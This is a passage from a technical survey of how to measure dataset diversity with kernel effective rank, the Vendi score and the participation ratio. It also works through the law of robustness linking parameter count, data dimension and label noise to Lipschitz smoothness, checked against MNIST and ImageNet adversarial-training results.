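The number of features explains the difference. The cosine kernel has 768 features here, so the effective rank can't exceed 768, but the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many. For a kernel with d features, Ospanov and Farnia proved that the number of points needed grows roughly in proportion to d. This guarantee is much weaker than the behaviour they measured. With 768 features, 20,000 points and 95% confidence, the error in the logarithm of the effective rank could still be as large as about 12.5, which excludes no possible value because the logarithm always lies between 0 and log 768, or about 6.6.

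Bach proved that the entropy can be estimated from N samples with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Ospanov and Farnia caution that this bound may not guarantee convergence at the sample sizes people use.

### Alternatives that settle sooner

Ospanov and Farnia proposed a truncated effective rank that keeps only the t largest eigenvalue shares and divides the remainder equally among them. For the 500 points with mutual similarity 0.5 and t = 10, the ten largest shares add up to 0.51. Dividing the remaining 0.49 adds 0.049 to each, which makes one share 0.55 and the other nine 0.05. The truncated value is about 5.4, compared with 44 for the full spectrum.

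For any kernel, the number of points needed to estimate the truncated value grows at most in proportion to t. In the experiments with t = 10,000, the truncated value settled soon after 10,000 points. However, the result also depends on the choice of t, and the truncated value gives little information about a long tail of small eigenvalues.

The participation ratio needs no such setting. Ospanov and Farnia proved that, for every kernel, estimating 1 divided by its square root from N sample points gives an error of order 1/√N. With 20,000 points and 95% confidence, the measured value would be between about 3.0 and 5.6 for a true participation ratio of 4, and between about 32 and 1,860 for a true ratio of 100. In their ImageNet experiments, the participation ratio nearly reached its limit with fewer than 10,000 images.

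Allerbo and Schön use a related measure that avoids the dependence on sample size. They average the squared normalised similarities over pairs of different points and subtract the result from 1. If every pair has similarity 0.5, the average is 0.25 for any number of points, and its reciprocal is 4. The ordinary participation ratio also includes each point's similarity to itself, so in the same example it is 3.1 for 10 points and 3.98 for 500. For random samples from a fixed distribution, the average is unbiased at every sample size, but its reciprocal is not exactly unbiased.

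Computing cost often decides which version is practical:

| Quantity | Points needed | Computing time grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, kernel with d features | roughly proportional to d | d²N |
| Effective rank, Gaussian kernel | more than 20,000 in the experiments | N³ |
| Truncated effective rank, from t sampled columns | at most proportional to t, for the truncated value itself | t²N |
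| Participation ratio | error shrinks as 1/√N | N² |

Doubling N makes a full eigenvalue calculation require eight times as much computation, and Farnia and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20,000 points. The column method in the third row, known as the Nyström method, reconstructs the whole kernel matrix from t of its columns. The reconstruction has rank at most t, so its effective rank cannot exceed t.

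We can still compare datasets fairly by drawing random subsets of the same size from each and averaging the effective rank over several draws. Repeating this at a few sizes shows whether the order of the datasets changes. Farnia and colleagues do much the same, with five or ten draws at each size.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, developed the most thorough use of effective rank as a measure of a dataset. Their score is the effective rank of a kernel matrix with ones on its diagonal. The idea comes from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of species frequencies gives an effective number of species. The Vendi score similarly gives an effective number of dissimilar items.

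The Vendi score can reveal differences in diversity that simpler measures miss. Friedman and Dieng tested two image generators on a dataset in which each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. Both generators produced all 1,000, but their Vendi scores were 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the real data. In another test, a molecule generator ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by the Vendi score, because it produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

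The scores depend heavily on the kernel. With the cosine kernel on 2,048-number embeddings from an image classifier, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) scored 19.5 and a 64-pixel version of ImageNet scored 43.9. When Farnia and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel and a different network's embeddings, images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet scored 889. The participation ratio of those images was only 34, so much of the entropy came from small eigenvalues. Friedman and Dieng warn that every dataset looks diverse if the kernel is too sensitive, and none does if it isn't sensitive enough.

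Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared the Vendi score with 20 other measures. They built sequences of 10,000-item datasets that differed in the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On simulated data, the Vendi score's average rank correlation with the correct order was at least 0.9 for all three types of difference. On sentences from Wikipedia, its average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the best measure, which is based on a graph of the embeddings.

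This is fairly good evidence that effective rank can order datasets of equal size by diversity, provided that the embeddings capture the relevant kind of diversity. When Su and colleagues switched to embeddings designed for writing style, the measures could no longer detect differences in meaning. The benchmark tested only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show that a dataset with twice the score needs a classifier with twice the capacity.

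### Diversity without labels

Friedman and Dieng note that random noise can get a high Vendi score. But noise images are trivial to classify if they all have the same label. So whether "complexity" is the right word depends on what we want to do with the data.

It is also unclear whether effective rank measures the complexity of the dataset or of the model. Loo and colleagues attribute it to the dataset, but Allerbo and Schön present their closely related measure as the complexity of a model. Their theorems fit both readings, because the measure rises with the degree of a polynomial kernel, which is a property of the model, and, for normally distributed inputs, with the number of input dimensions, which is a property of the data. Neither result depends on the labels, and shuffling them at random would leave the effective rank under a fixed kernel unchanged.

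The number of examples that a kernel method needs does depend on the labels. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method, fits a weighted sum of similarities to the training points by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the function's size. The penalty's weight λ is the regularisation strength. The method splits the training labels into one component per eigenvector of the kernel matrix and multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ_i by

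λ_i/(λ_i + Nλ).

Kernel ridge regression multiplies the component of the labels along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix by a factor between zero and one. The factor is close to one for large eigenvalues, so those components are kept almost completely, and close to zero for small ones, so those components are nearly removed. The sum of these factors is the degrees of freedom, which *Sharp analysis of low-rank kernel matrix approximations* (Bach, 2012) describes as an implicit number of parameters.

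### One spectrum, two labellings

Suppose 100 points form ten groups of ten. Two points have similarity 8/9 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The kernel matrix has ten eigenvalues of 9, whose eigenvectors are constant within each group, and 90 eigenvalues of 1/9, whose eigenvectors sum to zero within each group. The effective rank is about 17.2.

With Nλ = 1, the factors are 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 for the ten large eigenvalues and (1/9)/(1/9 + 1) = 0.1 for the other 90, so the degrees of freedom are 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.1 = 18. This is close to the effective rank only because of the chosen λ. The degrees of freedom would be about 93 with Nλ = 0.01 and about 5.7 with Nλ = 10.

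We can label the points in two ways. The "shared" labelling assigns +1 to every point in five of the groups and −1 to every point in the other five. The "split" labelling assigns each label to five points in every group. Both labellings have 50 points in each class, but the vector of shared labels lies in the span of the ten leading eigenvectors, while the vector of split labels lies in the span of the other 90.

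| | Shared labels | Split labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Degrees of freedom at Nλ = 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Kernel–label alignment | 0.316 | 0.004 |
| Prediction for a new point in a +1 group | 0.89 | no such group |
| Prediction for a new point in a mixed group | no such group | 0 |
| Error at the training points | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Norm of the smallest exact fit | 3.3 | 30 |

The method classifies a new point using only its similarity to each training point, and that similarity is the same for every point in a group. When the points in a group share a label, one example from the group is enough to learn it. Under the split labelling, the positive and negative examples in each group cancel, so adding more evenly split examples would not help.

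The error in the table is the average squared difference between the fitted values and the true values of ±1, when the training labels contain noise with variance 0.25. Fitting multiplies the true values by 0.9 for the shared labels, which contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and by 0.1 for the split labels, which contributes 0.9² = 0.81. Fitted noise adds 0.25 × (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²)/100, or about 0.02, in both cases.

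The last row concerns smoothness. A fitted function's norm is its Lipschitz constant when we measure distances between inputs in the kernel's feature space. The minimum norm needed to fit the split labels exactly is nine times that needed for the shared labels, although the two datasets have the same effective rank.

### Alignment and the number of examples

Kernel–label alignment measures how much of the labels lies along the leading eigenvectors. For a sample with label vector y, it is yᵀKy divided by the squared length of y and by the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues. The alignment is 9/√811.1, or 0.316, for the shared labels and (1/9)/√811.1, or 0.004, for the split labels. Labels assigned by coin flips would have an average alignment of 0.035.

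Heyraud and colleagues call the participation ratio the effective kernel rank, and show that its square root is the sum of the kernel's alignments with a complete set of perpendicular target functions. In the example, this sum is √12.3, or about 3.5. Because the participation ratio combines the kernel's alignment with every possible task, we cannot use it to judge how well the kernel suits the task we have.

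For a fixed λ, the degrees of freedom are also the same for every labelling, but the λ that predicts best depends on the labels. Bach worked out the consequences for several rates of decay. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i², the effective rank is about 5 however many points we add. If the squared label components also fall as 1/i², the degrees of freedom at the best λ grow as √N and the prediction error shrinks as 1/√N, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many examples. If the label components fall much faster, the degrees of freedom grow only as the fifth root of N, and the same reduction takes about 18 times as many examples.

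Degrees of freedom, unlike effective rank, also have a proven connection with model size. Bach studied replacing the full kernel method with a smaller one that uses p randomly chosen columns of the kernel matrix and has p adjustable weights. The smaller method keeps nearly the same prediction error if p is proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to a version of the degrees of freedom. This version is based on the data point with the most influence on its own prediction, so outliers can make it much larger than the usual sum. In experiments on synthetic data and three standard regression datasets, the number of columns needed to come within 1% of the full method's performance stayed fairly close to the degrees of freedom. These results are for prediction with squared error, without any attack on the inputs.

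## Estimating the required capacity with the law of robustness

Bach's degrees of freedom connect a kernel's eigenvalues to the size of an ordinary model. The law of robustness gives an estimate for a robust model from the number of examples, the dimension of the data, the label noise and the smoothness we require, without using a kernel matrix.

### A conjecture about two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) first proposed the law as a conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. Suppose n points are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and each is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. They conjectured that, with high probability, any network with one hidden layer of h neurons that fits these data has a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed multiple of √(n/h).

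Fitting the data without regard to smoothness takes only about n/d neurons, or about 100 for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. The conjecture implies that a network this small has a Lipschitz constant of order √(10,000/100) = 10, and that reducing the constant to order 1 takes about 10,000 neurons, one for each data point. Each neuron has roughly d weights, so p is about hd and √(n/h) is about √(nd/p).

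Bubeck and colleagues also tested this on trained networks, using the largest gradient they found at random points as a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant. As d grew, this gradient stayed roughly constant in networks with n neurons and rose roughly in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d neurons.

They proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when n is about equal to d. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved it for bounded weights, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved it up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU networks with weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke's 2021 theorem is the version that applies to deep networks.

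### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem applies to n independent examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1, under conditions on the functions, the inputs and the labels.

The functions must depend smoothly on p bounded parameters. This means that no two allowed parameter vectors are more than W apart, and moving the parameters by a distance s changes the output by at most Js at any input. Neural networks with bounded weights satisfy this. J can be very large, but the result depends only on its logarithm.

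The law of robustness requires a bound on the size of the parameters. Without one, a single real parameter could index a list of functions that together approximate every smooth function, so a class with one parameter could fit anything. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to construct a three-layer network that violates the law.

The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

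P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

Here E f is the mean of f over the distribution. Suppose c = 1, L = 1 and d = 1,000. Then f differs from its mean by 0.1 or more on at most 1.4% of inputs, even though two points on a sphere of radius 1 can be 2 apart. For d = 10,000, the bound falls to about 4 × 10⁻²². The inequality holds with a moderate c for uniform distributions on spheres and for Gaussian distributions scaled so that a typical point has length 1.

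Real images come in clusters, and a smooth function can easily take one value on cats and another on lorries. The theorem therefore also covers mixtures of distributions that each satisfy isoperimetry, provided n is large enough relative to the number of components.

The labels must be noisy, meaning that the variance of the label for a given input, averaged over inputs, is above zero. This average is the noise level σ².

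Under these conditions, and if d is large compared with cL²σ²/ε², the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every function in the class at once. If the average squared training error is at most σ² − ε, then

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/(σ√(Cc))) · √(nd/(p log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ))),

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f and C is a fixed number. Leaving out everything except n, d and p gives the usual summary, a Lipschitz constant of order at least √(nd/p). For a constant of order 1, p must then be about nd, the figure given earlier.

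### Why a small class of smooth functions can't fit random labels

The core of the proof is a counting argument, which is easiest to follow with coin-flip labels and an exact fit.

Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before any data is drawn. Suppose that half the labels are +1 and half are −1, and that the mean of f is at most zero. To fit the data, f must equal 1 at every point labelled +1, which is at least 1 above its mean. By isoperimetry, the probability of this at any one point is at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). The points are independent, so the probability of this at all n/2 points is at most that bound raised to the power n/2, or roughly exp(−nd/(4cL²)). If the mean of f is positive, the same argument works with the points labelled −1.

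For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with L = 2 and c = 1, the probability at one point is at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability at all 500 is below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰.

Training chooses a function after seeing the labels, so we have to account for how many functions it could choose from. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of N functions fits the labels is at most N times the probability that a single function does. In the example, a class needs at least 10²⁵⁰⁰ functions to have a real chance of containing one that fits.

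A class with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but most are nearly identical to others. We can lay a grid over the parameter space, fine enough that every function in the class is very close to the function at some grid point. If a function fits the data, the nearby grid function almost fits, so we only need to count grid points. With 100 settings per parameter, there are 100^p = 10^(2p) grid points, so reaching 10²⁵⁰⁰ takes 1,250 parameters.

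In general, the logarithm of the number of grid points is p times a logarithmic factor. The class can contain a fit only if this logarithm exceeds a multiple of nd/L², so L must be at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors.

A weight shared across many positions in an image, as in a convolutional network, counts as one parameter. The logarithmic factor also depends on the architecture. For a network with D layers, J can grow exponentially with D, so the bound weakens to √(nd/(Dp)). Bubeck and Sellke show that this dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' largest singular values stays moderate, and they know of no example in which depth reduces the number of parameters needed.

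The same counting argument applies to networks shrunk after training. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, s log p replaces p in the bound. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, therefore gains at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

### Why the labels must be noisy

If every label equals g(x) for some smooth function g with few parameters, then g itself fits the data perfectly and there is nothing to prove. With noise, the label is g(x) + z, where g(x) is the average label for the input x and z is unpredictable. The training error of f is then the average of (g + z − f)², which expands to

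average of z² + 2 × average of z(g − f) + average of (g − f)².

The first term is close to σ². The average of zg is close to 0, because g(x) contains no information about the noise. The last term can't be negative. So if the total is ε below σ², the average of zf must be at least about ε/2. (The proof uses ε/4, to leave room for random fluctuations.) A function that fits below the noise level must therefore correlate with the noise in its training labels. With the noise variance of 0.25 and training error of 0.01 from an earlier example, ε is 0.24 and the average of zf is at least about 0.12.

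Under isoperimetry, it is hard to fit the noise with a smooth function, because such a function is nearly constant over most of the distribution and a constant times the noise averages out to about zero. Only the function's small deviations from its mean can correlate with the noise. For a fixed function, the probability that they correlate strongly enough shrinks exponentially in ε²nd/(cL²), and the counting argument then applies as before.

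It follows that the law places no limit on a model whose training stops at the noise level. It also follows that less noise means a weaker law. A squared error can't be negative, so ε is at most σ², and the factor ε/σ in the theorem is at most σ. Solving the bound for p, and ignoring the constants and logarithms, gives

p of order at least (ε/σ)² · nd/L², where (ε/σ)² ≤ σ².

If the labels are coin flips, σ² = 1 and an exact fit needs a capacity of at least order nd/L². If each ±1 label instead has a 2% chance of being flipped, σ² is 1 − 0.96², or about 0.08, and this minimum is at least twelve times smaller.

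### How close the bound is to the true minimum

A simple construction shows that about nd parameters are also enough. Place a bump on each training point, with the height of that point's label, and add the bumps together:

f(x) = Σ y_i g(‖x − x_i‖), where g(0) = 1 and g falls to 0 within a short distance.

Nearly all pairs of random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about √2 apart, and as long as n isn't exponentially large in d, all pairs are at least 1 apart with high probability. If the bump around each training point falls linearly to zero at distance 1/2, no two bumps overlap, so their sum fits every label exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Specifying the sum takes n(d + 1) numbers, because each training point has d coordinates and one label. Bubeck and colleagues had already built a similar fit from a two-layer network with one neuron per data point, where each neuron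 responds only in a small cap around its point.

For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, the bumps use 101,000 parameters. The counting argument ruled out fewer than about 1,250 at the same smoothness, and the formula nd/L² gives 25,000. So the law has the right dependence on n and d, but it leaves a wide range for the number of parameters needed.

We can use fewer parameters if we accept a rougher function. We project all the points onto a fixed subspace with d′ dimensions and build the bumps there, which takes about nd′ parameters. Projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(d′/d), so the bumps have to be steeper by a factor of √(d/d′). Since d′ is about p/n, the Lipschitz constant is of order √(nd/p), as in the lower bound. For example, using a quarter of the parameters doubles the Lipschitz constant. This works until d′ falls to around log n, where some of the projected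 points come too close together.

The sum of bumps would make a terrible classifier, because a new point on the sphere is typically about √2 from every training point, where f is 0. The construction shows that the theorem can't be improved much as a statement about fitting training data. A classifier that must also be right on new images might need more than nd parameters, or far fewer if it never fits the noise.

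### From the theorem to a number

People estimate the required capacity by multiplying n by d and ignoring the rest of the formula. This estimate is based on how the bound scales, but the constants in the proof are much too loose to support it.

The simplest version of the theorem has explicit constants. For a finite class of N functions, the probability that any of them fits the data with error at most σ² − ε is at most a small term plus 2N exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)). With ε = 0.5, c = 1 and L = 1, the exponent is −nd/40,000, so if nd is 9 million, the bound rules out classes whose log N is below about 225. Each parameter adds a logarithmic factor to log N, which is about 60 in a four-layer network with 200,000 unshared weights between −1 and 1. The explicit bound would therefore exclude only networks with up to three or four parameters.

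The theorem also requires a large sample. Even for a distribution with a single component, it needs about 267,000 examples for ε = 0.5 and 99% confidence.

Proofs of this kind normally have loose constants, and nobody suggests that three parameters are enough in practice. But because the constants are so loose, when nd matches an experiment, the theorem has not predicted that match even to within a factor of a hundred.

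### MNIST

In the best-known experiment on capacity and robustness, Mądry and colleagues started with a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, with layers of 2 and 4 filters followed by 64 fully connected units, and repeatedly doubled all three widths. They trained each size separately on ordinary images, on images altered by the one-step attack, and on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small steps that raise the loss, while keeping every pixel within the allowed shift, here 0.3.

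With ordinary training, bigger networks resisted the one-step attack somewhat better, mainly when the shifts were small. Networks trained on the one-step attack overfit to it and had no resistance to PGD. With PGD training, the smallest networks predicted the same class for every image, and the loss on attacked images kept falling as the networks grew.

Bubeck and Sellke compared these results with the law. On their reading of the published curve, robust accuracy jumps from about 10%, which is chance, to about 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters, and reaches about 95% at around 3 × 10⁶. Doubling the widths roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the experiment locates the jump only to within a factor of about four. The accuracies also depend on the attack. A network of the larger size had 89.3% robust accuracy when Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps from each of 20 random starting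 points.

The prediction uses n = 60,000 and an effective dimension d that Bubeck and Sellke guessed to be between 15 and 150, because digits fill only a small part of the space of possible 784-pixel images. The product nd is then between 9 × 10⁵ and 9 × 10⁶, which they round to 10⁶ to 10⁷. This overlaps with the range in the experiment. The classical rule of one parameter per equation gives tens of thousands, well below the experimental range.

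They called the comparison highly speculative, and listed several reasons:

- The effective dimension is a guess. Published estimates put it slightly above 10 for MNIST, but these may not measure the dimension that matters for isoperimetry.
- It isn't clear what counts as noise in MNIST, where nearly all the labels are right. They suggested treating the error of good ordinary models, a couple of per cent, as the noise level.
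- The law is about training error and the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiment measured robust accuracy on test images. They assumed that good robust accuracy implies both a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant.
- The law measures perturbations by Euclidean length, and the experiment limited the shift of each pixel. A shift of 0.3 in all 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, so the two kinds of limit allow very different attacks. They expect a version of the law to hold for pixel-wise limits.

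The second of these points affects the estimate more than it seems to. If the noise amounts to a 2% chance of a flipped label, the factor (ε/σ)² is at most 0.08, and the estimate falls to at most 7 × 10⁴ to 7 × 10⁵, a range that also overlaps with the experiment. The estimate also depends on the required smoothness, because a classifier allowed a Lipschitz constant of 3 needs only a ninth as many parameters as one held to a constant of 1. Given how much these assumptions can vary, almost any result between 10⁵ and 10⁷ would have looked like agreement. The MNIST comparison is a reason to take the law seriously as a rough guide, but it is not a strong test of the law.

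### The ImageNet forecast

Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet. They took n as 1.4 × 10⁷ images and assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 2 × 10⁵ numbers in each image. They concluded that good robust models would need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. By their account, robust ImageNet networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters, so they raised the possibility that good robust models didn't exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

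That forecast dates from 2021, and robust image models have grown since. Wang, Li and colleagues took the largest step in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), where they trained AdvXL, a network with about a billion parameters. They put the previous largest adversarially trained model at about 200 million. To limit computation, they trained mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Their training data included DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. AdvXL reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet against shifts of up to 4/255 per pixel, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This was 11.4 percentage points above the previous record.

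Models from 2025 and 2026 have stayed at about this size:

- Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, adversarially trained an image encoder of a standard design with about 0.6 billion parameters, also on DataComp-1B. It kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks of the same size, without any training on ImageNet's labels.
- *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) left the largest available image encoders out of its adversarial training because of the computing cost.
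- Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, still chose the AdvXL networks as their large robust image encoders. They attached robust encoders to a language model with 7 billion parameters and adversarially trained the combination. In total size this comes close to 10¹⁰, but most of the parameters belong to the language model, and the tasks were captioning and answering questions.
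- Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four strong robust classifiers trained on ImageNet, the largest of which had 198 million parameters.

The LipNeXt networks are at most about twice the size of AdvXL. None of these image classifiers reaches the lower end of the forecast, so nobody has tested the forecast directly.

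Robust accuracy rises with size among the existing models. In Reznik and colleagues' comparison, it was 42.2% for a network with 44.5 million parameters, 49.7% for one with 86.6 million, and 60.1% and 62.3% for two with just under 200 million. AdvXL continues the trend. But these networks also differ in architecture and training recipe, and AdvXL was trained on about a thousand times as many images as the standard ImageNet set contains, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the added parameters.

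*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 30 robust ImageNet models in a public catalogue have a mean robust accuracy of 46.7%. On unaltered images they average 73.1%, 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same architectures. Under the law of robustness, these shortfalls would be due to too few parameters, but they are equally compatible with too little data, weak training methods, or images that become truly ambiguous once an attacker alters them.

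The forecast is also less certain than its range suggests. It assumes 1.4 × 10⁷ images, the size of the full ImageNet collection, but researchers usually train and compare robust classifiers on ImageNet-1K, a subset of about 1.28 million images. The forecast also implies an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000, whereas one of the published estimates that Bubeck and Sellke cite to support their MNIST range puts ImageNet at about 40.

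| Images | n | Dimension used | nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet, as in the forecast | 14 million | 700 to 7,000 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.28 million | 700 to 7,000 | 9 × 10⁸ to 9 × 10⁹ |
| Full ImageNet | 14 million | 40 | 5.6 × 10⁸ |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.28 million | 40 | 5 × 10⁷ |

AdvXL has a billion parameters, which is between a hundredth and a tenth of what the first row requires and 20 times what the last row requires. If the last row were right, even the 200-million-parameter classifiers would have had enough parameters for years, and there would have to be another reason why they still fail on more than a third of attacked images. Counting AdvXL's 1.3 billion web images as n would raise the requirement to between 10¹² and 10¹³ parameters with the forecast's dimensions, although this would apply only to a model that fitted those images' captions below their noise level.

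Nearly all of this disagreement comes from d. We can count the images and parameters and bound the noise, but we can only guess which dimension to use in the formula, and the guesses for ImageNet differ by a factor of more than 100.

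## Checking whether the law applies

Even with the right value of d, nd/L² is a sensible estimate of the required capacity only if the data, the model and the training goal meet the theorem's conditions. Later papers have relaxed some of these conditions and shown that others can't be dropped, so each is worth checking separately.

### Are there enough examples?

Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves the law again with explicit constants. If nε² ≥ 2¹² log(16/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every function that fits ε below the noise level has

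Lip(f) ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)), where Q = p log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ).

For ε = 0.5 and 99% confidence, this takes about 121,000 examples, fewer than Bubeck and Sellke's version needs. The requirement grows as 1/ε², and ε can't exceed the noise level, so cleaner labels call for more data:

| Labels of ±1 | Largest possible ε | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1 | 30,000 |
| 3.3% flipped | 0.128 | 1.9 million |
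| 2% flipped | 0.078 | 4.9 million |

The middle row uses the share of wrong labels that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) quotes for the most-cited datasets. With MNIST's 60,000 images, the theorem applies only to fits at least 0.71 below the noise level. For ±1 labels, that would require about 23% of them to be wrong.

Having enough examples doesn't guarantee a useful bound. Peter also proves that if Q is at most nε²/1,024, then with high probability no function in the class fits ε below the noise level. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 only if Q is below nε²d/(2¹⁸c). When d/c is less than 256, this limit is lower than nε²/1,024, so the theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models that can't fit the data that well. Bubeck and Sellke's guess of 15 to 150 for MNIST's effective dimension puts d/c below 256 if c is about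 1.

Peter made no attempt to find the best constants, so this is not evidence that the law fails on MNIST.

### Do smooth functions of the data stay close to their means?

The factor d in the law comes entirely from isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues drop that assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded space. The chance that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more is then at most

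2 exp(−t²/(2D²L²)),

where D is the largest distance between two inputs. Isoperimetry gives the same expression with d/c in place of 1/D². Without the d, the counting argument yields a Lipschitz constant of order at least ε√(n/p), which no longer rules out a smooth fit with about n parameters.

Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may be enough, and note that a network with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. But a weaker lower bound doesn't show that a smaller model works. It also gives very little information about models that can fit the data. Wu and colleagues found that fitting below the noise level takes roughly nε² parameters even without any smoothness requirement, and at p = nε² the bound ε√(n/p) equals 1. So, constants and logarithms aside, the bound is at most 1 for any model large enough to fit the noise. Von Berg and colleagues similarly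 point out that general tail bounds of this kind improve on a bound that ignores smoothness only when L is below 2/D.

Wu and colleagues' second result holds for any number of parameters. As n grows, points in a bounded space become crowded, and a function that fits their noisy labels must change quickly between neighbours, so its Lipschitz constant is of order at least εn^(1/d). With 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is 3.0 for d = 10 but only 1.08 for d = 150, so this bound matters mainly for low-dimensional data.

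The two bounds can be combined when the data satisfy isoperimetry. Peter calculates that they are equal when n^(1 − 2/d) = cQ/d. For 60,000 points in ten dimensions with c = 1, Q is then about 66,000. Beyond that size, the limit comes from how closely the points are packed, and the law is no reason to expect more parameters to help.

Nobody can verify isoperimetry for a real dataset, because it concerns every smooth function, but we can show that an assumed value of d/c is too large. Peter shows that isoperimetry limits the variance of any function with Lipschitz constant 1 to at most 4c/d. The distance to a fixed reference image is such a function. If it has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the dataset, its variance is 0.01, so d/c is at most 400. For clustered data, we would have to run this test within each cluster.

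Von Berg and colleagues tested what happens when concentration weakens. They trained four-layer networks of increasing width to separate 784-dimensional Gaussian data with a linear boundary. When c was moderate, the average distance from the data to the network's decision boundary grew with width, then levelled off. When they increased the data's variance, which also raised c, the distance varied irregularly with width and shrank in the widest networks. They caution that confirming this would require testing more widths and harder datasets.

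### Are the data heavy-tailed, clustered or dependent?

Peter keeps the full √(nd/p) rate under three weaker assumptions about the data, but relaxes only one at a time.

The first extension lets the probability of a deviation t from the mean fall more slowly, as exp(−t) instead of exp(−t²). It covers suitably scaled log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, such as exponential distributions and uniform distributions on convex shapes. It also introduces an extra factor of log d inside the square root. Photographs of several kinds of object probably don't follow a log-concave distribution, since a log-concave density can't have separate clusters.

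This extension also requires Q to be at most 61n. At ε = 0.5 that allows at most about 13 parameters per example, so it doesn't cover models with nd parameters when d is larger than that. Peter proves that some limit on Q is necessary by constructing data with an enormous number of independent coordinates and one candidate function for each. With so many candidates, one almost certainly matches all the labels by chance, and its Lipschitz constant is smaller than the law would allow. The counterexample needs a Q of more than 2²⁸n, so the true limit could be far above 61n.

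The second extension covers mixtures whose components have different isoperimetric constants. Peter's theorem uses the average constant instead of the worst one, which Bubeck and Sellke's theorem has to use. If 99% of the data have c = 1 and 1% have c = 100, the average is 1.99, which makes the bound about seven times stronger. The number of examples needed still grows with the number of components. With ε = 0.5 and 99% confidence, ten components require about 1.6 million examples. If each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K were one component, the theorem would require about 230 million.

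The third extension covers Markov chains, in which each input depends on the one before, as consecutive video frames roughly do. The rate is unchanged, but the sample size must grow as the chain's pseudo-spectral gap γ shrinks. The gap is 1 for independent data and close to 0 for a chain that changes slowly. At γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the theorem requires about 24 million examples.

It also limits Q to nε√γ/2,709. Even at γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is only about n/5,400, while independent data can't be fitted below the noise level unless Q exceeds about n/4,100. The Markov version is therefore useful mainly for small ε.

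### Are the weights bounded?

Bubeck and Sellke's three-layer counterexample shows that the law can fail when weights have no size limit. Shmalo proves that, up to a logarithmic factor, the law holds even without that limit for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations when inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere in at least three dimensions or from a Gaussian distribution.

The proof relies on the kinks in such a network's output, which are the jumps in slope at the hyperplanes where ReLU neurons switch on. Two neurons with huge weights can almost cancel away from their hyperplanes, but if the hyperplanes differ, the kinks can't cancel at a typical point of either one. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't have a jump in slope larger than 2L, so when L is small, every kink is small, however large the weights that produce it. Shmalo rewrites the network in terms of its kinks,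 which bounds its parameters and makes the counting argument work.

The resulting bound depends on the number of distinct kinks, not the number of neurons, so adding redundant neurons doesn't weaken it. The proof doesn't apply to smooth activations, because combinations of smooth neurons can stay smooth while their weights grow without limit.

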